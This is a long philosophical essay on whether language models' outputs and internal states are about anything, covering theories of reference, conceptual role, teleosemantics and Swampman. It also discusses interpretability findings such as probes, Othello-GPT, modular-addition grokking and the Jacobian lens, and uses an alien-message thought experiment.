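They hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because only it reaches beyond words and internal states to the things themselves. They use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how a language model could have this grounding, since such a model works with vectors, long lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

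### Borrowed words

The child who asks who Napoleon was couldn't pick him out of a row of portraits, but her question is still about him. So the octopus's failure with the coconut doesn't prove that its word refers to nothing. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained such cases by facts outside the speaker's head. Somebody names a baby, other people start using the name, and later uses refer to that person because a chain of uses leads back to the naming. These theories, called externalist, allow for deference, which means using a word with the meaning it has for others who know more.

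Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* retells their example of Lucy, who first hears of Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her maths teacher. Her claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but the name she uses still refers to Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen think the same can hold for a model that learned "Peano" from people who used it for Peano. They think Bender and Koller were wrong to treat the training text as bare form, because it consists of forms "with particular histories of meaningful use".

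Kripke required more than a chain, however. Whoever picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give that name to your pet aardvark, you aren't using it for the same person. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, something like a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They admit they can't show that models have this intention, but they see no clear argument that models can't have it.

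Millière and Buckner report that two other philosophers try to explain reference without the intention. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design serves the same purpose as the intention, which was to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, because a system built to reproduce patterns of use does that anyway. Pepp (2025) rejects the requirement altogether. Citing children and people who refer to something involuntarily, she concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough.

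Koch's reply is the more convincing of the two because it keeps what was right about the aardvark example. A chatbot told that Napoleon is the user's aardvark will discuss what Napoleon eats without bringing up Waterloo, so something in it distinguishes the two uses of the name. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, it is hard to see why a tape recorder playing back the name wouldn't refer to the emperor too. Some philosophers would accept that, but it means that referring to something requires very little.

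When several people share a name, the existence of a chain of uses also doesn't settle which person's chain is relevant. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a name used by an AI system refers to the dominant source of the information the system received about that name in training. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's information about "Muhammad", then the model is talking about the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score.

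That objection assumes that the model uses the same vector for every Muhammad. The model does start with one vector for each token, but each layer of the network then updates that vector using the surrounding text, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which ends up with different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play". So a model can treat the boxer and the bank customer differently.

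Rhee accepts that models can inherit reference from human usage but thinks this explains too little. The name "Paris" has one history of use for the city in France and another for the city in Texas, and an account of reference should explain how a model selects the right one. For Rhee, a speaker refers to Paris through a pattern of abilities, such as telling the two cities apart, accepting corrections and returning to the topic later. These abilities show whether a particular speaker has maintained the connection between word and city that the history of use established.

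### A web of words

Other defenders of language models explain meaning without starting from reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that many meaningful expressions have no clear object to refer to. Nobody can point at justice, and there are no perpetual motion machines. Such expressions, they say, get their meaning from their conceptual role, which is their place in a network of inferences and links with other concepts. Understanding "perpetual motion machine" means knowing that such a machine would run forever without fuel and that physics rules it out. People reveal these links whenever they write, so a model could learn them from text without contact with the things themselves.

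If a concept's meaning is its place in the whole network, though, a view philosophers call holism, then changing one link could change every meaning in the network. If you learned that tomatoes are fruit, for example, you would then mean something different by "tomato" and by "salad", and it would be hard to say that you had discovered a fact about what you used to call tomatoes. Defenders of the network account can reply that only some links belong to a concept's meaning, but then they have to say which ones.

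Working out what would make sentences true from the links between them is also hard. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* makes this point with "and", the sort of word that suits the theory best. A sentence of the form "A and B" is true if both parts are true and false otherwise. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this rule becomes a table in which the result is 1 only when both inputs are 1. But the same table also describes an AND-gate, an electrical component in which 1 may stand for a high voltage. A system that fits the table means "and" only if its inputs are already true or false, and whether a model's sentences are true or false at all is the question at issue.

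The same paper describes an imaginary language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its speakers had written exactly the text that English speakers wrote, training would have produced the same model. So the model's weights don't determine which of the two languages its words belong to. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks meaning lies entirely inside the network. Externalists can accept it, because they think two identical models could refer to different things if they had learned their words from different communities.

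Piantadosi and Hill rely on Ned Block's version of conceptual role theory. Millière and Buckner add that Block required the network to mediate between sensory inputs and behaviour, which a model trained only on text doesn't do in any straightforward sense. They also think it's unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferences or only simulate them. Conceptual role may still explain part of what a model gets from text. A model that has never encountered a tomato can know that a tomato isn't a mineral, which someone who could only repeat the word wouldn't know.

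### Internal states with a job

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that some of a model's internal states are in their own right about things. Their later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, sets out two conditions for this. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long and indirect chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

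The selection condition deals with the problem of the frog and the bee. If evolution preserved the frog's internal state because it helped frogs catch flies, then the state's function is to detect flies, and it is in error when a bee triggers it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text easily meets the condition about information. The people who wrote it live in the world, so what they wrote about a storm depended on the storm. Humans also rely on such indirect connections, though unlike a language model they have direct ones too. Most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only from books, diagrams and what other people say.

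The condition about selection is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so its internal states may only have the function of tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond that post-training changes what counts as success. Suppose a base model often names Sydney as the capital of Australia because many people make that mistake. Developers then train it to give accurate answers, and this training preserves the states that lead it to say "Canberra". It preserves them because Canberra is in fact the capital, so on this account they have the function of carrying information about Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the pieces because that helps it predict the next move.

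Schüle doubts that post-training matters this much. He thinks it mainly controls a model's output without significantly altering its internal representations, and he points out that earlier GPT models showed similar semantic abilities before developers added such training. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that selection can give something a function just by preserving it, as natural selection preserves a heart that already works. Still, it is odd that a round of training might change what an internal state is about, from text to Canberra, without changing the state or what it does.

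Another difficulty is that people who rate answers reward what they believe to be true. If the raters all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the states that survived training would track that opinion rather than the fact. Raters' opinions usually depend on the facts, which may be enough for most purposes. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answers instead, so the raters' beliefs have no effect. But this works for only a small part of what models talk about.

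In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) denies that a model has standards of its own. On this view, people decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences, however capable the model becomes. It also holds that making a genuine claim requires taking part in a practice where others can challenge the speaker and hold them to account. This is a plausible account of who is responsible for a wrong answer, but accountability is less plausible as a requirement for being wrong, since a frog that snaps at a bee has made some kind of mistake even though nobody can hold it to account.

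Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer to the world without a camera or a body, because a model trained on text can meet both of their conditions. They also deny that having either is sufficient, though many people, like those who offered Searle the robot reply, would expect it to help. A model that receives images may have learned only patterns of pixels. And if someone attaches a language model to a robot to turn spoken orders into movement commands, the model's states don't become about the room just because another part of the machine moves through it. Whether those states are about the room depends on whether training selected them for their part in successful behaviour. Training does select states this way in some newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with the robot's own positions and movements.

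### Do models mean anything by what they write?

The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye wrote *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* to defend the conclusion in its title. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right communicative intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
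3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

In an example meant to show that meaning needs intentions, a woman called Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they take her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. Her intention decided what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' interpretation would have made the sentence true.

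Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to words in general. Any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and a speaker has to follow the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. They don't require Sita to think about conventions before she speaks. Her intention can be implicit, which means that her thought about the animal explains why she said the words.

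Hattiangadi and Schoubye's bat example doesn't show that a word used without an intention is meaningless. Without an intention, "bat" might mean either the animal or the baseball bat, but both are English meanings of the word. To conclude that it has no meaning at all, one has to show that only an intention can connect a speaker with English in the first place. Koch's reply applies here, since training on English text might do that just as well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a case in which Sita overhears someone say that a bat was stuck in the window, and later reports what was said without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. They accept that her report means whatever the original speaker meant. They also accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. A language model writes new sentences, so it remains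 open how much of the original meaning survives.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying that models have the right attitudes. One is that a model assigns "bat" the same vector whatever it means, but this is true only before the first layer processes the sentence. Another is that the same kind of network can learn from proteins or from the brain activity of a fish, so the model can't know that its vectors represent language. But nerve cells that process speech don't know that their signals represent language either, and people still understand what they hear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that if a model has any intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens, because developers trained it to do that. This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy.

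Hattiangadi and Schoubye's comparison with a human speaker is stronger. In their example, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She recognises the two places, remembers that the F train goes most of the way, and gives directions because she believes they are right. They say that nothing like this happens in a model, which has stored only which tokens tend to go together. Whether that is true depends on what training has built inside the model, and we can't learn that from a general description of training. By their definition, an implicit intention exists when a thought with the right content explains the words. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that some of a model's states are about things and help to produce its answers, the model has part of what an intention requires.

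A chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly may answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion also has the awkward consequence that there is no fact about what "bat" means in that answer. People treat the answer as if a competent speaker had written it, and can even gain knowledge this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this pretended meaning ersatz meaning. It explains why chatbots are useful, but it would explain that equally well if the answers really were meaningful.

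Cappelen and Dever defended nearly the opposite view in 2025. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, they argue directly that language models have beliefs and desires, because models can answer questions and make suggestions. This inference is natural with people, since someone who sincerely answers a question normally believes the answer. But a sceptic will say that a railway timetable also answers the question of when the next train leaves, and nobody thinks the timetable has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever's argument works only if chatbots answer questions in the same sense as people do, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny.

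Unlike a timetable, a chatbot takes follow-up questions and often defends or withdraws what it said. Some philosophers, known as interpretationists, think that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by attributing them. On this view, consistency is important. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model picks its tokens partly at random and may contradict itself when someone asks the same question twice. Goldstein and Levinstein also think it is crucial whether a model's outputs are stable enough to explain as the pursuit of goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

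Even someone who thinks that models' words only inherit their meaning from human writing may have to accept that models have intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) hold that a language model is a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning from the human writing in its training data, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. They call this view bibliotechnism, and they also raise a difficulty for it, the novel reference problem. Models can apparently give new names to things. Suppose a model draws a crab out of keyboard characters, names its left claw "Blim", and then writes that Blim is bigger than the other claw. No human ever used "Blim" for that claw, so the name can't have inherited its reference from anyone.

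They respond by adopting interpretationism, on which the model intends "Blim" to refer to the claw if saying so is the easiest way to explain its behaviour. Pepp suggests a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind without any full-blown belief or intention about it. The model can keep using the name correctly when you ask it to redraw the crab with a smaller Blim. This is a problem for the view that the model has only copied the human practice of naming and that the reader connects "Blim" with the claw. A reader's interpretation may give the word its meaning for the reader, but it doesn't explain how the model changes the correct claw.

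### What would "veth" refer to?

Unlike "Blim," "veth" stands for a word the aliens already had. No human knows what that word meant, and nothing in the AI's training text used it. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, this may hardly matter, because the translators wrote "veth" to mean whatever the aliens meant, and the AI picked the word up from the translation. When the AI asks why adults veth, it is asking about vething, just as the child is asking about Napoleon.

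Koch's version needs some adjustment to cover "veth". He relies on a model reproducing patterns of use from its training data, and "veth" has no pattern there. He would have to appeal instead to the AI's general ability to follow how a new word is used within a message. He also defends inherited reference mainly for names and natural-kind words, such as "tiger". If vething is a ceremony with rules, it may be harder to say what a chain of uses leads back to. The version with the raw signal has no translators, and if mechanical repetition is enough for reference, an AI that merely plays back the right group of pulses may refer to vething before it discovers that the pulses are a message.

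The AI can infer part of the conceptual role of "veth" straight away, at least in the English version, which says that every adult veths before the long cold. Storing food fits this description, and so does mating or making a will. More sentences would rule some of these out. If the message explained vething in words that the translators could render, and the AI's grasp of those words was grounded, it could learn "veth" as the person with the stove learned "cold". Holism has the awkward consequence that the AI would seem to mean something different by "veth" after each sentence, and so could never learn more about the same activity. And if two alien activities fitted everything in the message equally well, nothing in the AI's network would determine which one "veth" meant.

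The account based on selection has the most trouble with "veth". Training cannot have selected an internal state for carrying information about vething, because no success in training depended on vething. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that training selected a general ability to form states for unfamiliar words, and that each new state gets its function from that ability. They would still have to explain why that function is to track what the aliens did, when tracking how the message uses "veth" would have served the AI just as well.

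An interpretationist can say the AI believes that every adult veths before the long cold, if that explains how it answers questions about the message. But the interpreter also has to borrow the word "veths" to state this belief, and knows no more about vething than the AI does. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, meaning depends on the speaker's intention, however little the speaker knows. A translator who copies "every adult veths" into her notes says something about the aliens because she intends to use the word as they did. On this view, the same sentence means nothing when the AI prints it, even if the AI has worked out more than she has about when adults veth.

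## What happens inside a language model when it reads?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model giving directions to New York University has stored only which tokens tend to go together. People with access to the model's internals can check this claim. A model's developers can read every weight and every number it computes as it processes a sentence, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Working out what those numbers do is the hard part, and the field that attempts it is called mechanistic interpretability.

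### Three tests for a representation

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. Engineers often call any pattern of activations a representation if it correlates with something in the input. Philosophers usually require more than correlation, as Millière and Buckner explain. The pattern must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong.

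After reading "The keys to the cabinet", most language models choose "are" over "is". Matching the verb to the nearest noun would give "is", so perhaps these models internally represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

To look for such a state, researchers run the model on many sentences and record the activations at one layer just before the verb. They label each recording "singular" or "plural" and train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two apart. A linear probe computes

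score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. A positive score means plural. In a toy case with only two activations, let w be (2, −1) and b be −1. A sentence that produces x = (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe calls it plural. A sentence that produces (1, 3) scores −2 and comes out singular. If the probe is also right about sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about number.

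The model might not use the information about number in its activations, though. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to answer when someone asks how old she is. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers erase it, leave the rest of the activations unchanged, and check whether the model still makes verbs agree with their subjects. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the model became worse at agreement.

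The remaining question is whether an internal state can be wrong. Suppose the model reads "The key to the cabinets" and wrongly predicts "are". If the probe classifies the subject as plural at that point, researchers can shift the activations until it classifies the subject as singular. If the model then predicts "is", its mistake probably came from a false internal state rather than a later step. But calling the state false assumes that its function was to track the subject's number, and neither the probe nor the erasure establishes that.

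Probes can also mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model's activations marked a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may instead have learned to detect something like a plain positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia.

### A board it never saw

Whether a subject is singular or plural is a fact about the text itself. The best-known evidence that a model can keep track of something its text doesn't describe comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show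 whose disc is on each square.

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". It never received the rules or saw a board. They withheld from training every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the search for a representation of the board inside the model. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" made many mistakes. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a sceptic could reply that a complicated enough probe computes part of the answer itself. Nanda and colleagues then labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear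 probes could read nearly every square correctly.

Both teams also changed the activations so that a disc in the model's representation of the board switched owner or disappeared. The model then predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is hard to explain if it was just repeating common sequences of moves.

Later work suggests that Othello-GPT works out the board using a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one coherent method. One rule updates certain squares only when somebody plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some units track how far the game has progressed and make the model more likely to predict edge squares late in the game. When few moves remain, the model appears to rely less on its internal representation of the board and more on such shortcuts.

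Someone who plays by rules of thumb can still know where the discs are, and the edits show that the model uses its internal board. But the local rules suggest that it will fail in positions that none of them covers. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves on this board, which many cognitive scientists would expect of a real model of the game.

### Concepts, facts and principles

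Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a matter of seeing connections, and they sort what researchers have found inside models into three tiers.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the different ways one thing can appear. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues examined Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations using a few "features" from a very large set. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", text about the bridge in other languages and photographs of it. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

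The middle tier is understanding of the state of the world, which consists of factual links between concepts. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses at least two routes to "basketball". The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for sports in general, while the name activates features for basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Beckmann and Queloz also put Othello-GPT in this tier, because it updates its internal representation of the board as the game goes on.

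The highest level is principled understanding, in which one procedure replaces many separate facts. A mechanism can be general without providing this. Many models, for example, contain an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. It works on any sequence, so it would help the AI in the artifact case continue a repeated group of pulses, but it doesn't connect facts. Beckmann and Queloz take their example of a principle from arithmetic.

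### From memorised sums to a rule

Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 plus 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network received examples of such sums but no definition of addition.

A model trained on sums soon got every training example right but nearly every other sum wrong, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

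The network had learned to turn each number into an angle. If a and b are the two numbers, the angles are

A = 360° × k × a / 113 and B = 360° × k × b / 113

where k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle grows. The network combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

With k = 1, 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. Their sum is 401.4°, which points in the same direction as 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because a full turn around the circle leaves the direction unchanged.

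It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

With only k = 1, the correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. Larger values of k separate neighbours better. With k = 20, 14 scores only 0.44. But larger values also produce false peaks. With k = 2, 70 scores 0.998, although it is nowhere near 13. With k = 1, 70 scores almost −1, so adding the two scores cancels the false peak. The network used five values of k, and only the correct answer scored high with all of them.

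Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of the network at different points in training to find out how it learned the trigonometric method. The method was already forming while the network still relied on memory. Training also penalised the large weights needed to store thousands of answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped as the network lost those answers.

This is a limited kind of understanding. The network can't produce an explanation of why 55 and 71 make 13, and it wouldn't work with a modulus of 114. But unlike a table of answers, it uses a rule, which shows that training on examples can produce rules nobody wrote down.

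Large models are messier. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the last digit and the last two digits, and gets 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix", in which good methods work alongside memory and shortcuts. The shortcuts sometimes override the good methods. Researchers found a mechanism that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but models still tend to reject a valid argument about apples being institutions because its premises are absurd. Finding a good method inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model used it to produce a particular answer.

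### Kepler without Newton

Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be next month. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and shrinks with the square of the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation. They used an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model extrapolates from a small amount of information. A model that had learned the law should extrapolate to forces that obey it.

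One model predicted the paths of planets very accurately, but the forces it predicted were wrong. Symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, produced a force law that made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, reports that no representation of gravitational forces emerged in a transformer the size of GPT-2, even when it was trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was still unclear.

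Modular addition plausibly differs because the network there needed something like the rule to get new sums right, while a well-fitted curve is enough to continue an orbit. The result is weak evidence about what a large language model would do, since that model would have been trained on text explaining Newton's laws. It matters more for the raw signal in the artifact case, which comes with no textbook. An AI could become excellent at predicting the next pulse without having anything inside it that corresponds to the reason adults veth.

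### Words the model doesn't write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to see some of what a model works out without writing it down. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activations at a middle layer would affect the tokens the model produces at that point and later, and average this over a thousand prompts. The result, called the Jacobian lens, turns a set of activations into a ranked list of words that those activations generally make the model more likely to produce.

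Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" at the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 similar prompts, the same kind of swap made the expected new answer the model's top-ranked one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

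To check whether the direction for "spider" simply has some "8" mixed into it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the answers worked at later layers than exchanging the animals did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

A model can also use the same internal state to answer different questions. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, it answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, a normal replacement worked 76 times and a double-strength one worked 101 times. Countries worked best and numbers worst, so the mechanism is far from universal. Still, the result counts against the claim that nothing in a model resembles Sita's recognising two places and remembering which train connects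 them.

Much of a model's reading bypasses these states. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these states. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence among the Spanish ones. What a model says about its reading can therefore differ from how it reads.

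Suppressing the ten strongest of these directions at each token, over a wide enough range of layers, reduced the model's score on two-step questions almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and find answers in a text. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it didn't have to hold the intermediate results internally.

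Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and reasoning. They don't claim that a model has the brain's architecture or take a position on whether it has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache write that the study changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a modest check on the method from outside the company.

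In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, which limits its use in the artifact case because "veth" has no token of its own. If the AI formed a new concept of vething, the lens might show the nearest human words, such as "hibernate" or "ceremony", and a researcher could easily mistake one of them for the AI's concept.

### What would the state be about?

Experiments can now test some disputed claims about models, such as whether a model passes through an intermediate "spider" state before answering "8". It is harder to settle by experiment what that state is about.

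Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random computer-generated games, so the discs in those games never existed. One could say that a state inside the model represents a disc on E5, or that it represents which moves may come next, given the moves so far. Editing the state changes the model's predictions in the same way on either description. Someone who thinks content depends on conceptual role may be satisfied that the states are related to each other as the squares of a board are. Someone who thinks it depends on selection will ask what training preserved the states for. They could disagree about whether the state represents a disc even if they agreed about every experiment.

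With the raw alien signal, researchers couldn't train the probe, because they would need examples labelled "about vething" and "not about vething", and nobody on Earth could supply the labels. They could use a sparse autoencoder to find a recurring feature, then change it and see whether the AI's predictions of later pulses also changed. If they did, that would show that the AI uses the feature, but not what the feature is about.

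## Can a newborn mind have thoughts about the world?

If the content of an internal state depends on what training preserved the state for, then the content depends on the past. The AI in the artifact case started running this morning, so it has hardly any past of its own. Philosophers have argued for decades about the more extreme case of a mind with no past.

### The man from the swamp

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes.

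Davidson's reason was that Swampman has never learned anything. He can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them. He makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it around houses or from people talking about them, so nothing has connected the sound with houses.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, everyone will probably agree that Swampman can't remember Davidson's life and is wrong if he thinks Davidson's house is his. The dispute is about the rest of what he seems to think. If it starts to rain, and Swampman says "It's raining" and reaches for an umbrella, most people would say he believes something true about the weather, but Davidson would say he doesn't believe anything.

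### Why a thought might need a past

Ruth Millikan had already denied thoughts to such a creature in 1984, but her main reason was that it had no evolutionary history. She helped to develop teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what it was selected to do. The argument against Swampman runs as follows:

1. An internal state has content only if it, or whatever produces it, has a function.
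2. Something has a function only if it has a history of selection.
3. Nothing in Swampman has such a history.
4. So none of Swampman's internal states has content.

The first premise is meant to explain how a thought can be wrong. If you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat, your internal state is wrong by some standard. Functions supply such standards. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, and a gland that can't secrete any still has that function, which is why we call it damaged.

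A thing's function depends on its history because only some of what it does counts as its function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive, so only the pumping explains why we have hearts. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if X's presence results in Z and X is there because it does Z. This definition was too loose. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, but letting the current through isn't the grip's function. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial in some way, while other philosophers require a process of selection.

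That process doesn't have to take millions of years. Several teleosemanticists also count learning, in which an animal keeps the responses that worked. This doesn't help Swampman, who has had no time to learn anything.

### Can present organisation be enough?

The philosopher Christopher Boorse objected to the second premise in 1976, before the Swampman example was introduced. He imagined a population of rabbits coming into existence by accident and claimed that we could still say what their organs were for. Fred Dretske answered this kind of example by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of the duplicate's fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel. Dretske argued that the gauge can't be broken, though we are tempted to say it is, because nobody designed it to do anything.

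Dretske may be right about the gauge, but it is harder to deny that Swampman has thoughts, because they seem closely connected to his experience. Many philosophers think that what you experience now depends only on what is happening in your body now. If so, Swampman sees red when he looks at a tomato, and it seems to him that something red is in front of him. That experience already seems to have content. Dretske's response was to deny that Swampman experiences anything. This is consistent, but people who found it odd that Swampman has no beliefs will probably find it at least as odd that he isn't conscious.

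Others reject the first premise and say the right organisation is enough for content. Swampman's brain links umbrellas with rain exactly as Davidson's did, so on a conceptual role theory he has the concept of an umbrella. An interpretationist would credit him with beliefs because those beliefs explain what he does. Searle would presumably agree that Swampman thinks, since Swampman has a normal human brain.

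Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, argues that Swampman's present abilities can't determine what he refers to. His disposition to react to Davidson's wife doesn't show that he is thinking of her, because he would also react to her sister Elise in a dark garden, or to a lookalike from Australia. Those reactions would be mistakes for Davidson, and if Swampman is thinking of Davidson's wife, something must make them mistakes for him too. Counting only his reactions under normal conditions doesn't solve the problem, because conditions that are normal for one person's concept aren't normal for another's. Millikan can tell beeches from elms at some distance in reasonable light because she learned to do it that way, whereas Swampman hasn't learned to do anything under any conditions.

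This is a good argument against the view that present abilities fix reference precisely, but history doesn't always fix it precisely either. The frog's ancestors survived because their visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things and because those things were food, so teleosemanticists disagree about whether the frog's state represents food or something small, dark and moving. If the frog's state can represent something even though its content is imprecise, Swampman's states may be able to as well, and he would then have vague thoughts instead of none.

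Another response is that our intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. Before anyone knew chemistry, people would have called any clear, drinkable liquid that fell as rain "water", and they would have been wrong if it wasn't H₂O. Millikan and Karen Neander argue that content may similarly turn out to be a matter of history, and that we should decide by asking which theory works best for people and frogs. This analogy shows that teleosemantics could be true despite our intuitions, but not that it is true. Chemists could analyse water, whereas whether content has a hidden historical nature is the question in dispute.

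Nicholas Shea's account falls between the two sides. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), he accepts that a new Swampman wouldn't immediately have settled content. But he thinks evolution is only one of the processes that can supply it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the others as learning from feedback and helping an individual organism or system to persist. So if Swampman's internal states guide him to food and keep him alive, they begin to acquire content. He might go from having no thoughts to having a few within days, without his friends noticing any change.

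### Three networks

An untrained network, a trained network that has just been switched on, and a network that has the same weights as the trained one by chance have all lived no life of their own, but they came about in different ways. The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that a trained network's organisation is rich enough for content and that its training was about more than text.

| View of content | History that matters | Untrained | Trained, just switched on | Same weights by chance |
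|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Learning among things and other speakers | None | Probably none | None |
| Teleosemantics, evolution only | Survival of ancestors | None | None | None |
| Teleosemantics, with learning | Training | None | Some | None |
| Shea | Evolution, learning or persistence | None | Some | None at first |
| Conceptual role or interpretationism | None | None | Some | Some |

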